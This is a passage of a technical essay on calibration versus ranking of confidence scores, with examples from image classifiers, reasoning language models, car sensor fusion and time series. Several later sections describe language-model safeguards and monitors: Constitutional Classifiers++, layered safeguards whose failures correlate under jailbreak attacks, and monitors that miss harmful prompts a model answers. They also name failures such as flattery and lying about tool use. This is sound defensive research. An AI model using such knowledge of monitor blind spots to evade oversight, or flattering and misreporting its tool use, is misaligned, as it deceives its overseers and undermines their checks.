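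Defining approximation error as the accuracy lost relative to the best classifier fixes this. Noise and approximation error then add up to the whole error rate among accepted cases, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound holds without the ranking term. The five sources are a sensible checklist, but the evidence about calibration and ranking has to come from the experiments.

### Four scores on three networks

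Rabanser and Papernot compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was the largest softmax output, and the second was the same output after temperature scaling. The third came from self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples while the network learns. The fourth came from a deep ensemble that averaged the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points.

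They repeated this for a small convolutional network (CNN) and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. The figures below come from Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which covers the same experiment. The gap is an average over all coverage levels, and lower is better for both measures.

| Score | CNN gap | CNN ECE | ResNet-18 gap | ResNet-18 ECE | WideResNet-50 gap | WideResNet-50 ECE |
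|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The small network is the clearest test. Temperature scaling removed almost all of its calibration error but reduced the gap by only 0.001. The deep ensemble had more than twice the ECE of temperature scaling but by far the smallest gap. On the two larger networks, temperature scaling didn't improve calibration much, so those columns are weaker evidence on whether good calibration helps ranking.

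The ensemble's smaller gap may not come from better ranking alone. Averaging five networks also changes the answers, and higher accuracy can itself shrink the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this for training methods that affect accuracy and ranking together. The choice of network also mattered more than the choice of score. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 cut the gap from 0.086 to 0.033, a larger reduction than any of the four scores achieved on a single network.

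To test whether anything computed from the image could predict errors better than the confidence score does, researchers trained a small additional network to forecast ResNet-18's errors from its internal features. During training on CIFAR-100, this error predictor came to outperform raw softmax and temperature scaling by a wide margin, but it barely outperformed self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, none of the scores left much room for improvement. On photographs of 196 car models, the ensemble was the only score that the error predictor consistently failed to beat.

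They interpret a large advantage as proof of bad ranking, but miscalibration can also produce one because the test measures squared error. In the running example, an error predictor that output the true rate for each band would improve the Brier score from 0.00174 to 0.00166, even though the bands are already perfectly ranked. Temperature scaling should have removed some of this miscalibration, so the remaining advantage probably reflects bad ranking at least partly.

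The same theory explains when calibration does improve ranking. If no error predictor can beat the score, the score must be calibrated within every subgroup the predictors can pick out, not only on average. In the earlier low-sun example, all 22,000 frames had the same score. Correcting the 2,000 low-sun frames separately would give them a risk of 0.005 and the others 0.00005, which puts them in the right order. The improvement comes from using the sun's position, which the original score did not reflect well enough.

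### An older disagreement

Earlier experiments on calibration seemed to conflict. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration can make a classifier worse at deciding when to abstain. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling can improve those decisions.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different corrections. The methods that Zhu and colleagues tested include mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, and a penalty on large logits. Both change the network itself, so its new scores need not keep the old order. A network trained to be less confident may lose confidence in its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Temperature scaling leaves the network unchanged and adjusts one number, the temperature. ImageNet has 1,000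 classes, so a new temperature can swap two images in the ranking in many ways, and some of those swaps can improve it. Rabanser and Papernot accept that the improvements are real but describe them as small.

How researchers measure ranking also affects the answer. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* against comparing AUROCs when a method changes the classifier, because each classifier then has its own set of errors. Suppose that, with a new training method, the camera component gets 100 more band A frames wrong but gives them all band E scores. The AUROC rises from 0.94 to 0.96 because these errors are easy to detect, but the component is worse, with 276 errors instead of 176 and 100 more fallbacks.

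They instead recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted cases over all thresholds. A method that makes the classifier less accurate does worse on this measure. They used it to compare about a dozen confidence scores on photographs of animals, medical images and other data. Some came from networks trained to predict errors, others from random variation in the output or from the distance to the training data. The plain softmax score did best overall.

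This is some evidence against the idea that more elaborate scores rank better, though the comparison did not include deep ensembles. Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration and failure detection as related but independent uses of a score. They criticize research on uncertainty for evaluating scores with single measures, such as cross-entropy, that mix the two.

A calibration method that can change the order of cases does not necessarily improve it. Rabanser's advice on binning and vector scaling changed. His thesis recommends some forms of binning, and vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately, as ways to improve the order. The conference paper advises against both for selective classification, citing Le Coz and colleagues, who found that histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered the AUROC. Vector scaling can reorder cases, but it has more parameters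 to fit as the number of classes grows, and Le Coz and colleagues show that it overfits when there are many classes.

### Confidence in reasoning models

Language models that work through a problem before answering also need a rule for when to abstain or ask for help. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, study how to calibrate these models' confidence without knowing the correct answers. They have the model answer each calibration question twice and record whether the answers agree. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but over many questions with similar scores, the share of agreements estimates how often the model would repeat its answer. This share tracks accuracy fairly well. They then use isotonic regression to replace the original score with the estimated agreement rate.

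The experiments covered nine open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and general questions. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of model and data set. Token probability is the average probability the model assigned to the pieces of text in its response.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement of its confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
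| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Recalibration cut the ECE of the token probabilities by about two thirds, but their AUROC fell slightly, as expected from a method that merges scores. The Brier score also improved, from 0.222 to 0.167, so neither a lower ECE nor a better Brier score proves that ranking has improved.

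To improve the ranking, Zollo and colleagues trained a simple model to predict agreement from the language model's internal values at the end of its response. With five answers per training question, this score raised the AUROC to 0.708. It still needed to be recalibrated on held-out questions, and without that its ECE was roughly twice as high. A version that used only the text of the question and response, processed by another model, did almost as well.

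Asking the same question another hundred times gave by far the best ranking, but its ECE was higher than that of either recalibrated score. If the only decision is whether to pass a question to a person, it is the best method in the table, provided the budget covers the extra answers. The recalibrated token probability has the lowest ECE but would be a poor way to choose which questions to pass on.

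When the models could abstain on between 5% and 90% of the questions, the learned score improved accuracy more than the token probabilities or the models' stated confidence did. The benefit of stated confidence levelled off at about 50% abstention. Zollo and colleagues left the recalibrated token probabilities out of this test because recalibration doesn't change the ranking. They also caution that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high score for it.

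Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a small multiple-choice test of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter version but left the gap to perfect ordering unchanged. Combining five fine-tuned copies improved both. Question difficulty had a much larger effect, at least on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the gap was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 for the noisiest. Moving to the 12-billion-parameter version only reduced the overall gap from 0.107 to 0.082.

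### What each side can conclude from a good score

Good ranking and good calibration often occur together because a network that estimates the class probabilities more accurately tends to have both, as the deep ensembles did. After training, however, improving one takes different work from improving the other. A strictly increasing correction fitted to labelled answers could make the hundred-answer score better calibrated, but it would leave the AUROC at 0.836. For the same reason, such a correction could not raise the AUROC of the token probabilities from 0.655. Raising it takes more information about each case, whether from other networks, internal features or repeated answers. It therefore makes sense to improve the ranking first and then recalibrate on data not used to build the score.

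For engineers who only need a fallback trigger, a lower ECE is not evidence of a better trigger. If a supplier reports that the camera component's ECE has fallen from 0.0016 to zero, the change may have left every tuned decision the same, or it may have merged bands B and C and raised the lowest possible cost by 10,000 units. The engineers should instead ask how many errors get through at the coverage they intend to use.

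A successful trigger is equally weak evidence that engineers can use the scores as probabilities. A tuned threshold works as well on the raw component as on a perfectly calibrated one, even though the raw component's scores imply only about a tenth as many errors as it makes.

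## Combining scores from several components

A strictly increasing correction to the camera's score doesn't change how that score ranks scenes. It can still change which scenes the car treats as safe if the car adds the camera's score to another sensor's.

### How rescaling one score reverses the combined order

Suppose the car also has a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) with its own network and score. Both components output log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the path is clear to the probability that it isn't. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the path is clear, 2 means about 88%, and 3.5 means about 97%. The car adds the two scores and slows down if the sum is too low.

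| Scene | Camera | Lidar | Sum | Sum with the camera's score doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |

X is the safer scene, and at first it has the higher sum. Then a software update doubles every camera score. This leaves each sensor's ranking unchanged but gives Y the higher sum. Retuning the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts only one scene now accepts Y, the riskier one.

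For this pair, any factor above 4/3 reverses the order. If both sensors had ranked X above Y, no order-preserving change to either sensor's scores could have reversed it. Such reversals can therefore happen only for scenes the sensors rank differently, but those scenes are the main reason to have a second sensor.

Some errors don't change how the car ranks scenes by the sum of the two sensors' scores. Doubling both scores preserves the order, and so does adding a constant to every camera score, as long as both sensors report on every scene. The car therefore needs scores on a common scale, which is a stronger requirement than a good ranking from each component but a weaker one than full calibration.

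### The rule for independent evidence

Adding log-odds is the right way to combine evidence under one assumption. Let $S$ mean that the path is clear and $U$ that something is in the way, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two sensors' scores. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid x_1,x_2)}{P(U\mid x_1,x_2)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(x_1,x_2\mid S)}{P(x_1,x_2\mid U)}$$

The last fraction is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable these two scores are when the path is clear and when it is blocked. Now assume that the scores are independent given the true state, so that for someone who already knows whether the path is clear, the camera's score carries no further information about the lidar's. The likelihood ratio then splits into one factor per sensor, and taking logarithms gives

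$$\ell = \ell_0 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the prior log-odds, which depends only on how often paths are clear, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the sensors' log-likelihood ratios.

Speaker recognition systems report $\lambda$ directly. A calibrated camera that reports the probability of a clear path gives $\ell_1 = \ell_0 + \lambda_1$, which already includes the prior, and a calibrated lidar gives $\ell_2 = \ell_0 + \lambda_2$. Adding the two counts the prior twice, so the correct rule is

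$$\ell = \ell_1 + \ell_2 - \ell_0$$

With $M$ components, one subtracts $(M-1)\,\ell_0$. Calibration matters because the derivation holds only if each $\ell_i$ is the true log-odds given that sensor's score. Brümmer and de Villiers warn that uncalibrated scores generally can't be used as log-likelihood ratios.

Counting the prior twice can be a serious mistake when obstacles are rare. In the running example, 0.176% of frames contain an obstacle. Suppose the camera and lidar scores for a frame are both correctly calibrated at a risk of 0.002, slightly above average. The combined risk is then about 0.0023, and the car should slow down in town, where the threshold is 0.001. Adding the two log-odds without subtracting the prior log-odds gives a risk of 0.000004, more than 500 times too low.

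If both sensors report on every frame, this mistake shifts every sum by the same amount, and tuning the threshold corrects for it. The shift matters if the lidar sometimes drops out. A frame with only a camera score, at a risk of 0.0004, would then look a hundred times riskier than the frame above, even though it is safer.

*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for pedestrian detectors that use colour and thermal cameras. The rule multiplies the detectors' probabilities, divides by the prior and rescales the results to sum to one. Most of the paper's experiments treat all classes as equally common, and on one data set this worked better than using the measured class frequencies. However, the detectors are evaluated by how well they rank detections, which is little evidence of whether a car could use the resulting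 probabilities.

### Average, maximum, product and vote

Engineers often use simpler rules. The table applies some of them to three frames, assuming that both sensors are perfectly calibrated and independent given the true state.

| Frame | Camera's risk | Lidar's risk | True combined risk | Average | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
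| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0023 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

In town the car should slow down for frames 1 and 2 and keep its speed for frame 3, where the lidar's strong evidence outweighs the camera's uncertainty. The average and the maximum both rank frame 3 above frame 2, so no threshold on either gives the right decisions, even though each sensor is calibrated. The product ranks the frames correctly, but its values are badly wrong because it leaves out the division by the prior. A tuned threshold between 0.000001 and 0.000004 would still give the right decisions.

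Chen and colleagues compared several rules on KAIST, a public collection of paired colour and thermal street images. They measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

| Detector or rule | Missed by day (%) | Missed at night (%) | Missed overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 14.6 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Thermal camera alone | 24.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
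| Average of probabilities | 21.7 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Average of log-odds | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Maximum | 13.3 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Trained combination | 10.7 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Sum of log-odds | 10.2 | 5.5 | 8.6 |

Averaging the probabilities was worse than using either camera alone. Chen and colleagues explain this with an example of two pedestrians. The colour camera detects the first with a confidence of 0.85, but the thermal camera misses them. Both cameras detect the second, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70. Averaging gives the second pedestrian a score of 0.75, below the first's 0.85, even though both cameras detected the second. Summing the log-odds raises the second pedestrian's confidence to 0.90.

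Taking the maximum score worked surprisingly well. It lets the colour camera dominate by day and the thermal camera at night, which captures most of the benefit of having both. *SGCP* (2026) takes a similar approach for cars that share detections, modelling the combined view of each patch of road as the best detection any car has of it. Taking the maximum still requires comparable scores, because an overconfident detector's score will be the highest whenever that detector is present.

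The car can avoid this problem by slowing down whenever any component's risk score is above that component's own threshold, because engineers can set each threshold to suit the component's scale. Under this rule, each component needs only to rank risks well and doesn't need calibration. But false alarms from different components add up. If two sensors each trigger needless fallbacks on 5% of frames, independently of each other, the car slows down needlessly on nearly 10%. The rule also can't combine weak warnings. In the car park, where the cost threshold is 0.02, both sensors give a risk of 0.01 for frame 1, so neither triggers a fallback, although the true risk is 0.055.

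A majority vote has the same advantage, since it only uses whether each component's score is above or below its own threshold, but it discards even more information. If one of three sensors gives a risk of 90% and the other two give 0.05%, the vote is two to one to keep going, even though the combined risk, again assuming independence, is about 42%.

A product can also serve as a design choice with no claim to be a probability. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, estimates the severity $s_i$ of twelve camera problems, such as fog, motion blur and a blocked lens, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health index:

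$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1-s_i)^{k_i}$$

The exponents $k_i$ are preset weights, from 0.76 for image compression to 1.84 for a blocked lens. An index below 0.6 counts as critical and can trigger a handover to the driver. Aher wanted one serious fault to outweigh several mild ones, which an average wouldn't ensure. A blocked lens with a severity of 0.3 lowers the index to 0.52, while fog, rain, low light and sensor noise at a severity of 0.1 each leave it at about 0.61. In tests on artificially degraded driving images, the index generally fell below a warning level of 0.8 before a standard object detector failed. This is evidence that the index ranks conditions usefully and that the threshold is reasonable, but an index of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

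### Training the combination

People who favour ranking can also answer the reversal example. Engineers can record both sensors together, label the frames, fit a function of the two scores and tune one threshold on its output. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each log-odds score, would halve the camera's weight after the update and rank X above Y again.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, consider forecasters who share their forecasts but not the information behind them. The best combined forecast is then the probability of the outcome given all the forecasts. Applying a strictly increasing function to one of the scores doesn't change this probability, because a function fitted to the new scores can undo the change. So in theory, the best combination doesn't need calibrated inputs. It also accounts for any dependence between the components,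 which the sum of log-odds ignores.

Anthropic uses a trained combination to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that guards the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, screens every conversation. If its score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the conversation too, and the final score is

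$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a raw score before conversion to a probability. In the experiments that led to this design, the researchers chose the weights to minimize successful attacks and set thresholds by the share of ordinary conversations they were willing to refuse. The design does not require a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% probability. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. People paid to break the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

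This is good evidence that a safeguard can work without calibrated probabilities. It is weaker evidence of how much the trained weights contributed, because Cunningham and colleagues optimized them on the same attacks they used for testing, and equal weights did almost as well.

Other safeguards for language models combine scores that have even less in common. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) takes a weighted sum of a classifier's confidence, a prompt's similarity to known attacks and the output of a model that judges whether one text implies another. It blocks prompts that score above a threshold, and it refers prompts to a person when they score near the threshold or the three modules disagree. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety classifier with detectors of unusual text. One detector measures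 how improbable the text is under a language model and another measures how far the model's internal values are from those it produces on the training data, so neither score is a probability of harm.

Feng and colleagues tested the combination on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about tool use. Adding the detectors raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on about 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The researchers warn that unusual conversations are often harmless, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice.

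### The data a trained combination needs

A trained combination needs labelled recordings from all its components at once. Brümmer and de Villiers use the rule of thumb that the data for fitting and testing a combination should contain at least 30 errors of each kind at the threshold of interest. In the running example, the camera alone lets 16 errors through in 100,000 frames at the best threshold, so collecting 30 errors takes about 190,000 frames. Better combinations need more data to tune because their errors are rarer. If adding the lidar prevents nine in ten of these errors, the engineers need about 1.9 million frames.

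Functions that combine raw scores also need new data for each configuration. A carmaker with five camera versions and four lidar versions has to record data and fit a function for 20 pairs, but would have only nine components to calibrate. After an update to one camera, a function trained on its old scores can rank detections in the wrong order until it is refitted. If the interface between components requires calibrated probabilities, the camera's supplier can recalibrate just the new version.

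Joint recordings can also be hard to get. Chen and colleagues note that large labelled data sets exist for ordinary cameras, but aligning paired colour and thermal images takes special equipment. Their results don't settle whether training is worth the effort. In their table for KAIST, the trained combination misses slightly more pedestrians than the untrained sum, 9.1% against 8.6%, but elsewhere in the paper they give 9.2% for the untrained sum and call training marginally better. On a second data set, which had inconsistent labels, the two methods performed equally well.

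### Fusion with and without calibration

*Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest test of calibration in this setting. It simulates groups of two to seven cars with lidars that share detections by radio. Each car sends the others a box around every vehicle it detects, with a confidence score. When boxes overlap, the usual method keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards the rest. This method uses only the order of the scores, but here it has to compare scores from different cars.

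One of the detectors was much more accurate than its scores implied. An overconfident detector in another car could therefore displace its good boxes with worse ones. Xu and colleagues corrected each detector separately with the increasing curve

$$c(s) = 1-(1-s^a)^b$$

where $s$ is the original score and labelled data determine $a$ and $b$. The table gives average precision, a measure of detection quality that depends on the order of the scores. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

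| Other cars' detector | No sharing | Shared, uncalibrated | Shared, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different stage of training | 0.602 | 0.691 | 0.734 |
| Different design | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.776 |

As in the reversal example, calibration improved the ranking of the combined detections, by about 0.05, even though it can't improve the ranking within any one car. The data were simulated, and part of the gain may come from discarding low-confidence boxes after calibration. Xu and colleagues also didn't test a trained combination, so their result shows only that calibration is better than leaving the scores uncalibrated.

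Calibration has a practical advantage over training, though. Each manufacturer can calibrate its detector on a public data set without revealing how the detector works or recording data alongside its competitors' cars. A car on the road may meet any mixture of makes, and nobody can collect joint data for every mixture.

Later designs for cooperating cars differ in the same way. In *UNCAP* (2025), cars calibrate the uncertainty of each detection before they exchange it. *CoSDH* (2025) instead discards other cars' low-confidence boxes and multiplies the scores of the rest by a fixed number below 1, so that the car's own detections usually take precedence. A fixed number can't correct one car's overconfidence and another's underconfidence at the same time.

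Calibration doesn't always make much difference. Chen and colleagues found that rescaling the thermal detector's log-odds barely improved their results when both detectors had the same architecture and the same kind of labels, presumably because the scores were already comparable. They note that for two such detectors, calibrating one to match the other is enough for ranking. Calibration became very important when they added a detector from another research group, and they had to shift its log-odds by a constant as well as rescale them. The constant matters because some detectors miss a pedestrian that others find, so the method compares sums with different numbers of terms.

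### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Combining calibrated scores can produce an uncalibrated one. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if each has positive weight. Frame 1 above shows why. Two independent warnings of 1% reinforce each other and raise the risk to 5.5%, but their average is still 1%. Two independent reassurances also reinforce each other, so their average overstates the risk.

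*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with forecasts of a quantity instead of a yes-or-no event. An equal-weight average of three forecasts implies an expected squared error of about 4.17, but the actual figure is 2.83, so the combined forecast is too cautious and overstates its error by almost half.

That caution can be useful if the components are already overconfident, because it offsets some of their overconfidence. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, averaging overconfident forecasts can produce better calibration than any of them has alone. Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has several overconfident networks and no data to calibrate them.

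Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the average through an adjustable increasing curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. For a yes-or-no event, the combined probability is

$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2\big)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ this is the ordinary average, and other values can push it towards 0 and 1. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses this method for weather forecasts and estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $w$ from past data. So this remedy also needs joint data, though only enough to fit three numbers. With fixed weights, the curve preserves the order of the averages, so frame 3 would still rank above frame 2.

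### Shared causes

Summing log-odds assumes that the components' errors are independent, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose the camera and the lidar each fail on one frame in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail on one frame in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as heavy fog, they fail together on at least one frame in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though each sensor still fails as often as its calibrated score implies.

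For two components with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same inputs, the rate of joint failure is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. In this example, a correlation of only about 0.1 accounts for the hundredfold increase. Aravantinos and Schlicht make the same reservation about redundancy, which reduces failure rates only if the parts are independent. They also regard probabilities as essential for combining sensor data in robotics, though not for detecting faults.

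Dependence between components distorts the combined probability more than the order. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the "lidar" score is a copy of the camera's. For a frame in band A, with a true risk of 0.0001, the rule for independent evidence gives 0.000006. For a frame in band E, with a true risk of 0.1, it gives 0.88. The frames are still in the right order, so a tuned threshold works as well as before, but anyone who relies on the probabilities will badly misjudge the risk. If the car also has a third, independent sensor, the order gets worse too, because the rule counts the camera's evidence twice and the third sensor's only once.

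This may explain why Chen and colleagues reduced missed pedestrians from 8.5% to 7.7% by adding a third detector, even though it used both the colour and the thermal images and so was clearly not independent of the other two. Their measure would not have shown whether the combined probabilities became too extreme.

A trained combination can learn to give less weight to components that overlap, but it can learn about joint failures only if the training data contain some. If joint failures occurred in one frame in 10,000, a hundred thousand labelled frames would contain about ten, enough to show that the components don't fail independently. If those frames contained none, the 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate would still be about 3 in 100,000, thirty times the rate expected if the components failed independently.

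Developers of language-model safeguards face the same problem, with the added difficulty that attackers look for weaknesses the safeguards share. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two open models and compared the failures of every pair. They could not distinguish any pair's correlation from 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get through than others.

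They also estimated how well the safeguards would perform together from measurements of each one alone. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks got through than predicted. The combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Correlation is unlikely to explain the higher refusal rate, because safeguards that tend to refuse the same harmless prompts refuse fewer of them in total. A likelier cause is that some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches the next one, an effect that only a test of the assembled system would reveal.

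Measuring how correlated components' scores are can help in choosing which components to combine. For Anthropic's safeguard, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and the probe needed far less compute than a second large classifier would have.

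A monitor's errors can also depend on the errors of the model it watches. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested several monitors with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. One of them, Latent Guard, compares a model's internal values with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. In one set of results, it had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed 13% of harmful prompts overall, but it missed 83% of those that the model went on to answer. If the monitor's errors were independent of the model's, we would expect it to miss 13% of those prompts too.

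## Using scores over time and after conditions change

A single camera also produces a score for each frame, and safety logic may combine the scores of successive frames into one judgement about the same stretch of road. Engineers may compare this month's scores with last month's to see whether driving has become riskier. A car may also keep the same threshold for years while its software and surroundings change.

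### Joining successive frames

One simple rule is to slow down only after three low scores in a row, so that a single bad frame doesn't trigger the brakes. Suppose 5% of frames get a needlessly low score. If frames were independent, a run of three would begin at one frame in 8,000. But a dirty lens or low sun usually affects the next frame too. If nine in ten needless low scores are followed by another, a run of three begins at about one frame in 25, more than 300 times as often. The rule also delays the response to real obstacles. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels almost three metres while it waits for two more frames.

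The three-in-a-row rule only checks which side of a threshold each score is on, so a good ranking is enough. A running average also depends on the size of each score. For example, the raw component's stated risk averages 0.0003 over three frames from band C and 0.00027 over one frame from band D and two from band A. With the true error rates, the averages are 0.002 and 0.0034, so the second group is riskier. Averaging also relies on the risk hardly changing within the window. With the true rates, a single frame from band E keeps a ten-frame average above the cost threshold of 0.001 until that frame leaves the window, even if the road clears immediately.

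In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured how strongly errors persist. They used 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs, each series taken as a car approached one sign. They added rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and six other problems to the images, and kept most of these constant within a series, as they would be on a real approach. A network classified each image separately, and after each image a majority vote combined its answers so far.

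The network got 7.9% of single images wrong, while the vote after ten images was wrong 3.7% of the time. If the errors had been independent, five or more of the ten answers would have been wrong in only about 0.05% of series.

Groß and colleagues then compared ways to estimate the probability that the vote is wrong. They started with an uncertainty wrapper, which gives a cautious error probability for each image. They combined these probabilities by multiplying them, which assumes independence, or by taking the lowest or the highest. The time-series wrapper instead uses a decision tree whose inputs also include the history, including how many earlier answers agree with the vote and how certain they were. In the table, lower is better in every column, and the Brier score is the sum of the next two columns, apart from rounding.

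| Stated error probability of the vote | Brier score | Poor separation of cases | Miscalibration | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Highest | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | below 0.00001 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0 |

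Treating the product as a probability is dangerous because almost all of its miscalibration is overconfidence. But it separates risky cases from safe ones better than any other rule except the time-series wrapper, so a threshold tuned on the product might still make a decent trigger. The wrapper's advantage also comes almost entirely from better separation. It had more information about each case, and it was only slightly better calibrated than an estimate from the latest image alone.

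Dependence between frames also weakens the certificates engineers get by counting errors. The earlier upper bound of 0.00029 on the selective risk, from 16 errors in 85,000 accepted frames, assumes that the frames are independent. If errors come in runs of ten frames, the 16 errors amount to about two incidents in 8,500 stretches of road, and the bound rises to about 0.0007.

A car can also use past frames to predict whether it will be safe a few seconds from now. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tested networks that take recent images and estimate the probability that a system will be safe a set number of frames later. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that steers by camera. For the physical car, safe means staying in the right-hand lane.

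The networks' calibration tended to worsen as they predicted further ahead. For the physical car, one image network had an ECE of 0.066 at 30 frames ahead and 0.280 at 90. Recalibration on held-out data reduced these to 0.029 and 0.075, but the more distant outcomes were still hard to predict. At 90 frames, the network's yes-or-no version classified 43% of unsafe situations as safe.

Mao and colleagues also put limits on the remaining calibration error. They aimed for limits that would hold 95% of the time, and on test data the limits held 96% to 99% of the time. For the physical car, the average limit was 0.063 in either direction, much too wide to compare a prediction with a cost threshold of 0.001. The guarantee applies to predictions averaged over groups of cases from independent runs. It doesn't cover successive frames of a single drive, where one cause can make many predictions wrong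 together.

### When errors become more frequent

Suppose a festival brings crowds onto the roads, and the camera component misses people in more frames only because there are more people to miss. The mix of scores stays the same among frames with errors and among frames without them, and only the share of frames with errors rises. Statisticians call this label shift.

Let $U$ mean that the output "path clear" is wrong and $S$ that it is right. As in the rule for combining sensors, the odds of an error given the score are the overall odds times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the same before and after the festival begins, so dividing the new odds by the old ones removes it and leaves

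$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times r, \qquad r = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(U)/P_{\text{new}}(S)}{P_{\text{old}}(U)/P_{\text{old}}(S)}$$

If the overall odds of an error rise fivefold, the odds for every frame rise fivefold too. The ranking stays the same, but band B's error rate rises from 0.0004 to 0.002, which is above the cost threshold. Band A's rate rises to only 0.0005, so the car should still keep its speed there.

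The test drive had 99,824 correct frames and 176 errors. If the errors in each band increase fivefold, to 880 in total, and the correct frames stay the same, a car that still slows down only for bands C, D and E accepts 80 errors and makes 15,640 fallbacks, for a total cost of about 95,600. Slowing down for band B as well reduces the total cost to about 70,700.

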